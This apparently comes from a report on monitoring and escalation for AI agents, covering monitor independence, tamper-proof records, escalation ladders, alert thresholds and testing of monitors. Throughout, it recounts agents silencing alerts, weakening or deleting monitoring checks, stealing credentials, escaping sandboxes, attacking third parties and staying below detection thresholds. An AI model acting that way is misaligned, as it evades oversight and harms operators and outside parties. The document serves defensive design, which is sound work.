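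The value of separation depends on how often agents attempt something bad. In the example of the shared harness, removing the common cause cut joint failures from 0.145% to 0.05% of bad actions. That prevents about one bad action a year from getting past both layers if agents attempt 1,000 a year, and about one a century if they attempt ten a year. A company whose agents draft marketing copy may reasonably decide against a second system, while a company whose agents attack software in tests, or write the code for its next model, has much more to gain from one.

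Using a model to read log entries costs much more than copying them to another machine, and it is also the part of monitoring that least needs a duplicate. A company can therefore start by separating the record and the alarm from the layers they watch, and pay for a second reviewer only where an undetected failure would be serious. It can also make the monitor a less attractive target by giving each part few powers. For example, a sensor that can add entries but can't read or delete them is of limited use to an intruder.

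### Second opinions from similar models

Moving a reviewer model to another machine doesn't change how it reasons. Yang found that pairs of language models missed the same dangerous actions far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The October incidents suggest how this can happen.

In the Slack case, the subagent gave a good second opinion when it warned against silencing the alerts. But it took orders from the agent it disagreed with, and it obeyed when the order came. In the migration, the subagent received the monitoring rule in Astra's softened wording, so it had little chance of noticing that the original was stricter.

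Auto-Review, a model outside the conversation that checks tool calls, was also already mandatory for all internal use of Codex. In Help Net Security, OpenAI did not say how Auto-Review judged these calls, but it says it already expected the reviewer to block attempts to circumvent security measures. Neither run stopped automatically. The reviewer may have accepted the agents' reading of their instructions, or it may not have treated the monitor as a security measure. OpenAI has since given Auto-Review specific instructions about misalignment monitoring.

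A reviewer of this kind is still worth having, but an operator shouldn't assume its errors are independent of the agent's. At least one layer should be something other than a language model, such as a fixed rule. In the Slack case, a rule that raised an alarm whenever the list of alert recipients became empty would have been enough. In the migration, a rule could have flagged any change that deleted the test for monitoring. Neither rule needs to interpret what the user meant, so a persuasive misreading of the instructions can't affect it.

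### The July breach had plainer causes

The Hugging Face breach is a poor example for this argument because the main failures were of coverage, judgement and communication. Making the monitors fully independent would not have helped when a monitor wasn't running, or when people had read an alert and set it aside.

This objection weakens the argument more than the other three do, because it concerns what went wrong in the best-documented case. It also means that a company should find out which of its agents are unmonitored, and make sure that someone can act on an alert, before spending much on shared components.

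However, coverage and independence are harder to separate than this suggests. The deployments that OpenAI's agents launched without monitoring were gaps in coverage, and they arose because an agent could choose the setting. SMARTmania reports that launching without monitoring is difficult with Codex, where the monitoring is part of the model service. It is easier with evaluations, because OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. If some workloads are exempt, monitoring has to be optional somewhere, and an agent setting up a workload can select the unmonitored option by accident. A company's coverage may therefore change without anyone deciding to change it.

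The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the original. For agents that could do serious harm, at least one record and one way to reach a responder should keep working after the constraints fail, even if the agent has gained the access those constraints were meant to block. Other monitors can share components with the harness where that makes the agent's actions easier to interpret.

### Anderson's reference monitor

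Computer security has had a similar set of requirements since 1972, when James P. Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Anderson described a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the program's user may access it. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

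Despite its name, a reference monitor is a constraint, because it refuses access. It doesn't judge whether a permitted action is wise, so it would let an agent with write access delete the failing test. But Anderson's conditions are a good guide to the parts of a monitoring plane that the other parts rely on, and they lead to four design rules.

### Records and credentials out of reach

The first step in tamper-proofing is to protect the record. The harness, the kernel sensor and the firewall should each send their entries immediately to a store on another machine that allows new entries but not changes to old ones. An agent that later takes over the harness can then falsify the harness's new entries, but can't erase the earlier ones that show how it took over. To make changes detectable, the store can attach to each entry a fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint.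 Anyone who alters an old entry would have to recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward to hide the change, and even then a recent fingerprint kept elsewhere would expose it.

The wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board shows why it is useful to keep a history that survives deletion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI had not publicly disclosed the episode, so much of the public evidence would probably have been lost without that history.

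The store also needs its own credentials, since a separate machine gives little protection if the agent can log in to it. If OpenAI had kept its security sensors' credentials in a different vault, under a different administrator account, the theft of 19 July would not have given the agents access to the sensors. Each credential should also allow only one job. A sensor needs to add entries and a detector needs to read them, but neither needs permission to change the alert settings.

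### An alarm for silence

Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the mechanism is harder to meet for a monitor than for a gate. A gate that stops working can block everything until someone repairs it, but a monitor that stops working raises no alerts, which is also what happens when there is nothing to report.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals. A separate program raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. This probably wouldn't have helped in the Slack case, because the monitor was still running and saving its findings, but the path from the monitor to people was broken. A better heartbeat is a harmless test alert that travels all the way to the responders' inbox or pager. If the monitor sends one every hour, and a program at the receiving end raises an alarm when it is late, nobody can silence the alerts for much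 more than an hour without someone finding out. The test alert has to follow the same route as real ones, because a separate route could keep working after the normal one has failed.

A deployment that starts without a monitor never sends a heartbeat, so nobody notices that the heartbeat is missing. The gap would show up only if someone compared the jobs started with the monitors reporting. OpenAI plans to go further and require a monitoring safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload. It would automatically terminate any workload that falls short, including any that has no monitor.

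US agencies recommend something similar for network traffic. The Vanguard USA reports that on 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which agents break out of human control during training and testing. One is to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. This satisfies Anderson's condition for network traffic only if the gateway is the sole way out. OpenAI's package server showed that this is easy to get wrong.

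### Separate approval for changes

The October migration removed the monitor and the test that protected it because the agent could edit both. A company can avoid this by keeping monitoring settings, the tests that check for them, alert thresholds and recipient lists in files that only a named group outside the project can change. An agent could still propose a change, but someone in that group would have to approve it. The approver should read the change before any explanation from the agent, since Astra's report left out the one thing they would have needed to know.

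Auto-Review now blocks attempts to disable monitoring, which will help, but it still depends on a model's judgement of what counts as an attempt. A file permission applies however an agent interprets its task. In the migration, part of the monitor's protection was a sentence that one agent weakened when passing it to another.

This rule could easily become a nuisance. Engineers change monitoring code for good reasons, and if every change needs another team's signature, that team will start signing without checking. The rule should therefore cover only a small set of changes, such as those that stop alerts from being sent, and leave out changes to an alert's wording.

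### Small enough to verify

Modern monitors fail Anderson's third condition. Nobody can completely analyse and test a reviewer model with billions of parameters, and OpenAI warns customers that its monitoring can miss issues and flag legitimate activity. Even a short monitoring program depends on an operating system and a login service that few companies could fully verify.

An operator can still keep difficult judgements out of the parts that most need to be reliable. The recorder, the hourly test alert, the permission on the settings files and the switch that stops the agent can be small programs or simple settings that an engineer can read and test. The reviewer model can then be large, fallible and often replaced. If it misjudges a session, the evidence is still in the record for another reader to find.

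## Escalation ladders: from a threshold to an action

Staff who can stop an agent also need to know when to do so. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had a correct alert, a correct explanation and a way to stop the run, but apparently no rule requiring them to use it. An escalation ladder provides such a rule through a list of severity levels, or rungs. For each rung, the company decides in advance what will happen, who will do it and how soon.

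### What a rung contains

A rung starts with a trigger, an event or reading that people can recognise without debate. "The agent used a credential that nobody gave it" is a usable trigger, but "suspicious behaviour" isn't, because two engineers can read the same transcript and disagree. The required action should be just as specific, for example "pause the session and keep its memory" instead of "investigate".

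Each rung also has a named person with the authority to act and a time limit. It needs a default for what happens if nobody answers in time. Without one, an alert at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, like OpenAI's on 19 July, may go unanswered until someone wakes up.

Companies can easily forget the last part, the conditions for resuming. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after taking the compromised server offline, although its leaders didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing. It was stricter after the breach. According to its technical report, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and required a separate review before restarting any other workload, including lower-risk cyber tests.

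Anthropic did something similar with its training environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them, and each had to pass a new review before it could be used in training again.

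The agent may also need a way to stop. In an assessment of four cases where its models broke into real systems, Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it was unable to abort its task. A tool for stopping and reporting a problem is easy to add and might have ended that run early.

### Five rungs for a coding agent

The company that employs the developer from the repair job could use a ladder like this one:

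| Rung | Trigger | Who acts, and how soon | If nobody answers | To resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | The agent reads a permitted file outside the project folder | The harness, at once | Nothing more happens | Not needed |
| 2. Notify | It deletes or switches off a test that the request didn't mention | The developer, within 4 hours | The change can't enter the main program | Not needed, because the session continues |
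| 3. Pause the session | It sends data to an unapproved address, or tries another route after a block | A program pauses it at once; the engineer on duty reviews it within 30 minutes | The session stays paused | The engineer establishes what left the machine and replaces any exposed password |
| 4. Stop the workload | It uses a credential that nobody gave it, or separate sessions leave each other messages | The engineer on duty, within 15 minutes | A program stops every session in the workload | The head of security confirms that staff have found the cause and closed the route |
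| 5. Stop the model everywhere | The same model gets past a security boundary in two unrelated workloads | The head of security or a deputy, within 30 minutes | A program withdraws the model's tools in all workloads | A senior manager outside the project approves, after the model passes tests built from the incident |

An event goes straight to the highest rung whose trigger it meets. The password upload starts at rung 3, while the deleted test stays at rung 2 because the developer can restore it from the project's history. If the agent then found someone else's login and used it, the case would move to rung 4.

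Rung 5 works only if the company has a list of everywhere the model runs. OpenAI evidently lacked a complete list in July, when it found a version of its research model still in use six days after the reported shutdown. On rungs 4 and 5, staff also need to save the records and the state of the machines before cleaning anything up.

### How sure is sure enough?

Many triggers are simple facts, but an anomaly detector or a reviewer model may produce a score, and someone has to decide which score is high enough to act on. Let *p* be the probability that the alert reflects real harm, *L* the harm that acting would avert, and *C* the cost of acting needlessly. On average, acting pays when

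*p × L > C*, or *p > C / L*

Suppose that stopping a workload costs $20,000 in lost work, and that an agent loose in the customer database could do $2 million of damage. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the company should stop the workload whenever *p*, the probability that the alert is real, is above 1%. It should therefore stop the workload even when 98 of every 100 such alerts are false.

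There are usually cheaper alternatives, and they pay at lower probabilities. They also avert less harm, because a person may read a notification too late, and a paused session may have left programs running elsewhere. With some invented but plausible figures:

| Response | Cost | Harm averted | Better than the response above it when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | $50 | $400,000 | 0.0125% (compared with doing nothing) |
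| Pause the session | $500 | $1,200,000 | 0.056% |
| Stop the workload | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | 2.4% |

The last threshold is 2.4% instead of 1% because the company is now choosing between a stop and a pause. The stop costs $19,500 more than the pause and averts another $800,000 of harm, and 19,500 divided by 800,000 is about 2.4%. Between 1% and 2.4%, stopping is better than doing nothing, but pausing is better than stopping.

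Stopping the model everywhere might cost $5 million, which is more than it could save if only $2 million is at stake. It can be worthwhile if the same fault threatens hundreds of customers. With $500 million at stake, the threshold is 1% again, but *p* is now the probability that the model itself is at fault across many deployments. One alarming session is weak evidence of that, so the trigger for rung 5 requires two unrelated workloads.

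The value of *p* comes from the detector's precision, which depends heavily on how rare bad sessions are. In the earlier example of ten bad sessions in a million, about 0.9% of first-stage alerts and about 30% of second-stage alerts were correct. With the figures above, a first-stage alert would justify a pause, and a second-stage alert a stop.

Nobody knows *L* this precisely, and an estimate that is ten times too low makes the threshold ten times too high. Partnership on AI gives three factors for estimating it roughly: the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and the agent's affordances (what its design enables it to do). High stakes raise *L*. If an action can't be reversed, a late response averts almost nothing, so any check has to come before the action. Affordances such as lasting memory and a free choice of tools make failures subtler, which is a reason to trust a low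 score less.

### A budget for delay

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the response comes too late. The delay is the time it takes to record the event, detect it, judge the alert and carry out the action. A company can estimate how long it has before the harm becomes serious, then divide that time among these four steps.

July's agents left little time to respond. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data at 04:38 UTC, and within 26 minutes the agents had posted working production credentials on their message board. On 26 June, they had gone from an administrator token to an administrator account of their own in 13 minutes. If a reviewer model checks a session every 30 minutes, an alert takes up to 30 minutes to reach someone, and people have 30 minutes to judge it, up to 90 minutes can pass before anyone starts to stop the agent.

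Twenty-six minutes is too short for that, however it is divided. The company could automate the response or move the trigger to an earlier event. The agents first reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, more than three days before the disclosure. People would have had almost no time to respond to a trigger for stealing credentials, but plenty if the trigger had been leaving the sandbox.

Detection can use up the time allowed for a response before anyone is alerted. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until at least August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts, so faster paging would not have helped.

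The number of alerts affects the budget too. If a responder needs ten minutes per alert on average, six an hour is the most that person can handle, and a queue forms well before that because alerts arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and variable handling times, the average time from an alert's arrival to a finished review is

*1 / (6 − a) hours*

where *a* is the number of alerts per hour. That is 20 minutes at three alerts an hour, 30 minutes at four, and two hours at five and a half. Averages also hide the slow cases. At four an hour, more than a third of reviews would take longer than 30 minutes, so a company that promises a decision within half an hour has to give each responder fewer than that. It can raise the threshold, hire more people or leave the cheap rungs to a program.

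OpenAI's reviewer of coding sessions raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, which is a light load if they are spread out. But an attack by several hundred agents could produce as many in an hour, so the system has to group related alerts into one incident.

### OpenAI's rules after July

OpenAI now has part of an escalation ladder, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. When its monitoring system surfaces something concerning, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

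The technical report of 26 August adds that these pages go out around the clock and that the people who receive them may end the experiments concerned. It also describes several parts that OpenAI was still building.

| In operation by late August 2026 | Still planned or in development |
|---|---|
| Notification of security and research staff, with 30 minutes as a goal | Automatic termination of evaluations when nobody answers a page |
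| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | A company-wide tool for halting evaluations by workload, agent or type |
| An expected pause if staff can't rule out real trouble within 30 minutes | A list of behaviours that require escalation, with a response for each severity level |
| Authority for paged staff to end experiments | Clearer rules on who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart |

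In late October, OpenAI reported that some critical alerts already paused the work automatically. It isn't clear whether these include alerts that nobody has answered.

The main improvement is that a run now stops in severe cases unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. In June, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. Under the new rule, the responders to the port sweep would have had no grounds for letting the run continue, because the sweep was real. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and a port sweep during a hacking test might not have counted as one. The planned list of behaviours would specify whether it does, so the list is the most important missing part.

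The time limits also don't cover how long an agent misbehaves before the system surfaces the activity, because the first 30 minutes begin only then. OpenAI can therefore meet both limits and still be hours late, although in the September escape a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a large amount, and it doesn't include the work of the people who answer the alerts.

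Thirty minutes may also be too short to establish "conclusively" that an alarm is false. On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that its models had apparently attacked real companies because the models took the companies for part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in a later assessment. The models had often written in their chains of thought that the internet they saw was simulated, and Anthropic now thinks it relied too much on those statements, even though its investigators had far more than half an hour. A responder under time pressure should dismiss a severe alert only on evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a firewall log showing that no traffic left.

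### Anthropic stops first, Google DeepMind plans ahead

Anthropic's rule for its internal cyber evaluations reverses OpenAI's order. A classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so the agent stops without waiting for anyone to respond.

This makes sense for tests because evaluators run them many thousands of times. Ending one by mistake does very little harm, so the formula above gives a very low threshold. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to do the same. Their monitor should be given the scope of the exercise, and should notify a person and end the exercise if a run goes outside that scope.

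Ending a task during training requires more care, because the model might learn to avoid triggering the stop, including by hiding the behavior that caused it. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging this, but did not explain how. OpenAI plans separate thresholds for training, with three possible responses: contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run.

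Anthropic also had trouble with the human step. Its reviewers wrongly dismissed monitors' flags on some training environments, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A ladder needs such criteria because tired reviewers find it easiest to call a flag a false alarm.

In its AI Control Roadmap, Google DeepMind (2026) treats an agent it doesn't trust as a possible insider threat, like an employee who already has access to the office. The roadmap resembles an escalation ladder but serves a different purpose. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* describes four levels of detection and three of response, with measures that include delayed alerts, access control and agent shutdown.

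These levels rise as models become more capable. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) explains that companies can start by evaluating what their agents do, then add alerts, and may eventually need systems that limit an agent's access or shut it down in real time. This roadmap helps a company decide which tools to build before it deploys a stronger model, but an engineer responding to an alert also needs a rule for which tool to use. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind has tried a prototype monitor on a million coding tasks. The prototype works asynchronously, so it belongs to the alert stage.

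### Four classes of nuclear emergency

Nuclear power plants have used escalation ladders for decades. In the United States, an operator that sees signs of trouble must assign the event to one of four classes: Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency or General Emergency. An emergency action level is a reading or condition, fixed in advance, that determines the class.

Loss of electricity is a good example, because a plant needs power to cool its fuel. Under the industry's standard guidance, NEI 99-01, a plant declares an Unusual Event when its safety equipment has had no outside power for 15 minutes. It declares an Alert if only one power source of any kind remains for that long, and a Site Area Emergency if none remains. If the plant is unlikely to restore power within a few hours (the exact limit varies by plant), it declares a General Emergency. Each class requires its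 own actions, from informing officials to recommending that people nearby shelter or leave.

US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require operators to be able to classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications, and then to notify state and local authorities within another 15. Operators may not treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the fault to avoid declaring an emergency. The commission adopted its system of four emergency classes after Three Mile Island, where staff did not declare an emergency until almost three hours after the accident began.

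An AI company could copy several of these features, including the ban on a grace period. On 5 July, OpenAI repaired its server quickly and resumed testing. A fixed emergency class for "agents took over a shared service" would have brought in more people even though the repair was quick. The nuclear scheme also lets the person in charge use their judgement to declare an emergency when no listed condition fits, and this discretion is even more necessary for a new technology.

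The comparison with reactors also fails in other ways. Engineers know from physics and long experience how a loss of power leads to fuel damage, but nobody has established how a reviewer model's severity score relates to the harm that follows. A reactor's instruments can mislead its operators, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did, but a reactor can't learn where the thresholds are, and an agent might. A single model can also run in thousands of places at once, unlike a reactor.

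At a nuclear plant, an automatic protection system shuts down the reactor within seconds. Declaring an emergency is a separate step that organises the people responding. The agent ladder combines the two jobs, so a slow decision about severity can delay stopping the agent. It would be better to separate them, letting a simple program pause the agent while people work out how serious the event is.

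### The right alarm and the wrong response

For a monitor called NEXUS, detecting trouble is easier than choosing how to respond (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, *NEXUS*, July 2026). It is designed to read an agent's plan before any tool runs, then allow the plan, block it, ask the user for confirmation, or send it back for revision.

NEXUS applies nine fixed rules, covering matters such as missing permissions and irreversible actions, and gives each violation a severity. It also searches the arguments of each call for passwords and sensitive files. Finally, a small statistical model estimates the probability that the plan is unsafe. The policy works from the top of this list and stops at the first line that applies:

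1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation: block if the risk score is at least 0.75, otherwise ask for confirmation.
3. A high-severity violation: ask for confirmation.
4. A medium-severity violation: send the plan back for revision.
5. No such violation, but a risk score of at least 0.70: ask for confirmation.
6. Anything else: allow.

On 128 synthetic cases, NEXUS separated safe plans from unsafe ones with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.949 out of 1. But it chose the correct response out of four in only 64% of cases. The rules alone had the same F1 score and chose correctly in 37%. The difference came from the risk score, which changed 35 responses from "confirm" to "block", all correctly.

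Even the 64% may be slightly too high. Hossain and colleagues used 300 of the benchmark's 428 cases for training, 63 for choosing thresholds and 128 for testing. Those numbers add up to 491, so the test set probably includes the cases they used to choose the thresholds.

NEXUS did worse on 200 harder cases that its designers wrote without matching the vocabulary of its rules. Its F1 score was 0.881, and the paper reports that 43.5% of its responses were correct, although the detailed results table implies 48.5%. Of the 71 plans it should have blocked, NEXUS blocked 30, asked for confirmation of 35 and allowed 6. It never selected revision, the correct response for 40 plans. The language model GPT-4o got 55.5% correct but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS.

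Errors in the middle of the ladder matter less than the percentages suggest, provided someone reads the confirmation requests carefully. If NEXUS sends a dangerous plan to a person instead of blocking it, that person can still stop it, whereas a plan that NEXUS allows goes ahead. However, careful reading becomes less likely as requests pile up and approval fatigue sets in. Companies should test the choice of rung separately from detection, since a high F1 score is almost no evidence that the system chooses the right rung.

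### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The upper rungs should include a call to the company's lawyers, because some incidents have legal reporting deadlines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which isn't in force yet.

| Law | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
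|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| EU | "Without undue delay" for serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | In force |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident has occurred | From 1 January 2027 |

A voluntary EU code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A company that follows it sends a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within fifteen for other serious harm, such as to health or property.

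These deadlines are far too long to limit the damage an agent does, and most of them start only when the company knows about the incident. California's definition is also narrow. For example, it covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company's own triggers therefore have to be much lower than the legal ones. The company also needs a separate rule for warning the owner of an affected system. OpenAI, for example, took four weeks to tell Australia's Medicare portal about its breach.

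### When stopping does the damage

An automatic stop can cause harm. If a program stops an agent halfway through moving a customer database, some records may be in the old place, some in the new and some in neither. An attacker who knows the triggers could plant text that sets them off to shut down a competitor's agents. If OpenAI is right that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, stopping a model everywhere could also switch off the defence during an attack.

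The risk of a bad stop is a good reason to choose stops carefully, but not to leave them out. The company can have the harness finish or undo the current operation before it pauses, and withdraw network access and credentials before it ends any process. It can keep a second model, or a simple set of rules, ready for security work. Programs can take the cheap, reversible steps on their own while a person decides on the expensive ones, and an automatic default can apply only if that person doesn't answer. *C* should also include the cost of a bad stop. If killing a database job could do $200,000 of damage on top of the $20,000 in lost work, the threshold for killing that job rises from 1% to 11%, and pausing it becomes a much better option.

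### Staying just below the line

An agent can do harm without crossing any fixed threshold. It might send out a large file in small pieces, or use each new permission only once. It doesn't have to know the thresholds, since an agent that keeps trying after each refusal will tend to find what the rules allow.

Thresholds on running totals can help catch sessions that become unsafe through a series of individually acceptable steps. Hossain and colleagues wrote 95 such sessions. NEXUS caught none of them when it checked each turn separately, but caught all 95 when it also tracked the sensitive items exposed during the session and the agent's accumulated permissions, unsafe attempts and spending. It raised no false alarms on 25 harmless sessions. The designers wrote both the sessions and the memory features, so the perfect score mainly shows that the earlier failures were due to the missing memory.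 Real agents may spread their actions over several sessions, which this memory doesn't cover.

A company can also keep the exact thresholds where agents can't read them, review a random sample of sessions that triggered nothing, and let responders act on their own judgement, as the nuclear scheme does. Even with these measures, a careful enough agent can stay below every threshold for a while, and the damage it can do in that time depends on its permissions.

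People can also keep an event below the threshold by understating its severity. If a severe rating would pause an expensive training run, staff who want the run to finish have a reason to call the event moderate. Whoever assigns severity should therefore not be responsible for the schedule, and someone else should later check a sample of the cases that ended on a lower rung.

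## How a monitoring system is tested

A company can test its escalation ladder by triggering it on purpose. For example, an engineer can put a fake database password in a settings file and have a script on a test machine send the file to an unapproved address through the harness that the agents use. The ladder in the last section requires the session to pause at once and the engineer on duty to review it within 30 minutes. If either step fails, the company learns of the fault without exposing a real password.

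A single test shows only that the chain can work. To measure how often and how fast it works, the company has to repeat the test many times.

### Six measurements

Suppose the company plants 100 fake uploads over a month, spread across the kinds of work its agents do. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agent activity that the monitor receives | 90 of the 100 uploads |
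| Recall on covered activity | Share of the bad events it receives that it flags | 81 of those 90 |
| False alarms | Alerts about innocent sessions | 14 a day |
| Delay to alert | Time from the bad act until a person has the alert | Under 30 minutes for 70 uploads |
| Delay to action | Time from the bad act until the agent can do no more harm | Under an hour for 60 uploads |
| Survival | The same measurements after a constraint has failed | 45 of 100 uploads flagged when the script has administrator rights over the harness |

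The first two measures set a ceiling on the rest:

*share of bad events detected from end to end ≤ coverage × recall*

If 90% of the uploads reach the monitor and it detects 90% of those, the system can catch at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. A perfect detector would raise this limit only to 90%, because the other 10% never reach the monitor. The actual result can be lower, since an alert may get lost or arrive too late.

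Companies usually count coverage as a share of traffic, but the formula uses the share of bad events. Suppose a monitor receives 99% of traffic, and 30% of bad events happen in the other 1%. With 90% recall, the company detects at most 63% of bad events (0.7 × 0.9). In July, OpenAI's coverage of its coding traffic did not help because the attack came from evaluations. A company may also count a workload as covered once the monitor is supposed to receive it, even if the monitor does not read parts of some sessions.

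A tester must measure recall and false alarms at the same threshold. Otherwise, they could lower the threshold to catch every planted upload, then raise it to report few false alarms.

Average delay can mislead because it leaves out missed events. If one monitor catches 60 of 100 events in five minutes each and misses the rest, its average delay is five minutes. If another catches the same 60 just as quickly and 35 more after an hour each, its average is about 25 minutes, although it is plainly better. The share of all planted events that reach a person within a fixed time is a more sensible measure, because it counts misses as failures.

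False alarms also lengthen delays. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's most urgent alerts generally reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, but that false alarms prevent the company from paging staff around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page staff at any hour. Paging is off for internal coding traffic and runs only in working hours for everything else. This is narrower than the round-the-clock paging that OpenAI described in August. An alert that arrives just after the working day ends at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, even if the detector worked quickly.

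### Measuring coverage with guardscope

Toyoda and colleagues published guardscope in November 2026 to measure the coverage of runtime controls, the products that check an agent's actions as it works. They sort these controls into eight designs by where the checking happens, from no check, through gateways and checks inside the harness, to checks in the kernel.

The measurement has two stages. The first analyses a control's source code and predicts which of the 15 routes from an agent's decision to its effect the control can check. The second runs 15 fixed actions and compares the control's log with the events that a separate kernel sensor recorded. The actions include calls to tool servers, file writes, new processes and direct network connections. Each one ends up in one of three categories:

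- Checked: the action crossed the point where the control makes its decisions.
- Prevented: something outside the control's policy blocked the action, such as a network filter.
- Bypassed: the action took effect without crossing that point.

guardscope doesn't take the control's log on trust. If the log records a refusal but the kernel sensor shows that the action happened anyway, guardscope reports the discrepancy. A script supplies the actions to a real harness with no language model involved, so every run contains the same ones.

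Before each run, guardscope also plants an action that the policy must refuse. The run starts only after the control has refused it and the refusal has appeared in the log. Without this step, a control that hadn't finished starting up would look like one that every action could bypass.

One set-up combined the permission checks of a harness called Pi with a gateway from Microsoft. It checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. The second set-up used ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel. It checked seven of those eight actions, killing one process as it started, but missed all the tool calls. Adding the two results gives 14 of 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run the set-ups together.

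ActPlane also shows why the second stage is necessary. By its analysis, a control in the kernel could check at least 13 of the 15 routes. The product itself checked only seven of the 15 actions, because it can intercept only the kinds of event its makers have built hooks for.

The analysis also suggests that buying more controls may not increase coverage. Five routes bypass every design above the kernel, so a company could combine a gateway with any number of checks inside the harness and still miss all five. Most of the existing products classified in the analysis use the designs with narrower coverage.

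The agreement between prediction and measurement is good evidence for the kinds of action in the test, but these use only four of the 15 routes. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi in the one design tested with both. The test actions don't reflect how often agents do each thing, so a score of seven out of 15 doesn't mean that a control covers 47% of real activity. An action also counts as "checked" even if the control misjudges it. A control that approved everything it checked would get the same coverage score as one that judged every action well, so a company has to measure recall separately.

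### Planted events

To calculate recall, a tester has to know how many bad events occurred, and nobody knows that number for real traffic. IT Brief Australia reports that this is why OpenAI needs more targeted tests and simulated attacks. When testers plant the events themselves, they know the number in advance.

The easiest way to test a monitoring system is to give its detector a made-up transcript of misconduct. According to Diario TI, OpenAI uses such transcripts along with recorded incidents and simulated attacks. A transcript tests only the detector, while a fake upload takes more work to arrange but also tests the sensor, the record and the path an alert takes to the engineer on duty.

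Planted events may not resemble real ones. Testers plant the misconduct they can imagine, and if they also wrote the detector's rules, they will tend to plant events that the rules catch. A planted upload may come in a short session with little else in it, while a real one may follow six hours of legitimate work. An agent told to misbehave may also write "I will now leak the file", whereas the agent that silenced OpenAI's Slack alerts believed it was following instructions.

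Agents may also recognise a test. In its account of measuring alignment, OpenAI warns that each generation of models gets better at spotting artificial data and obstacles, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may be obvious to the next. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model that notices a test to behave better. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the rates they measured didn't match those in real use.

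An agent's recognition that it is being tested also changes the evidence the monitor sees. If the agent writes that a password file is obviously fake and then uploads it, a reviewer model may treat the upload as part of a test and allow it. The company would then underestimate how well the reviewer handles real leaks.

To get more varied test events, OpenAI uses auditor agents, which search for ways to make another model misbehave. An auditor can change the task and its environment, observe how the model responds, and adapt its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and making up replacements for lost records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards detect this conduct. The misconduct is more realistic than scripted misconduct because it comes from the model, but the auditor still decides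 where to look.

### No misses in 100 trials

Suppose the monitor flags all 100 planted uploads. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

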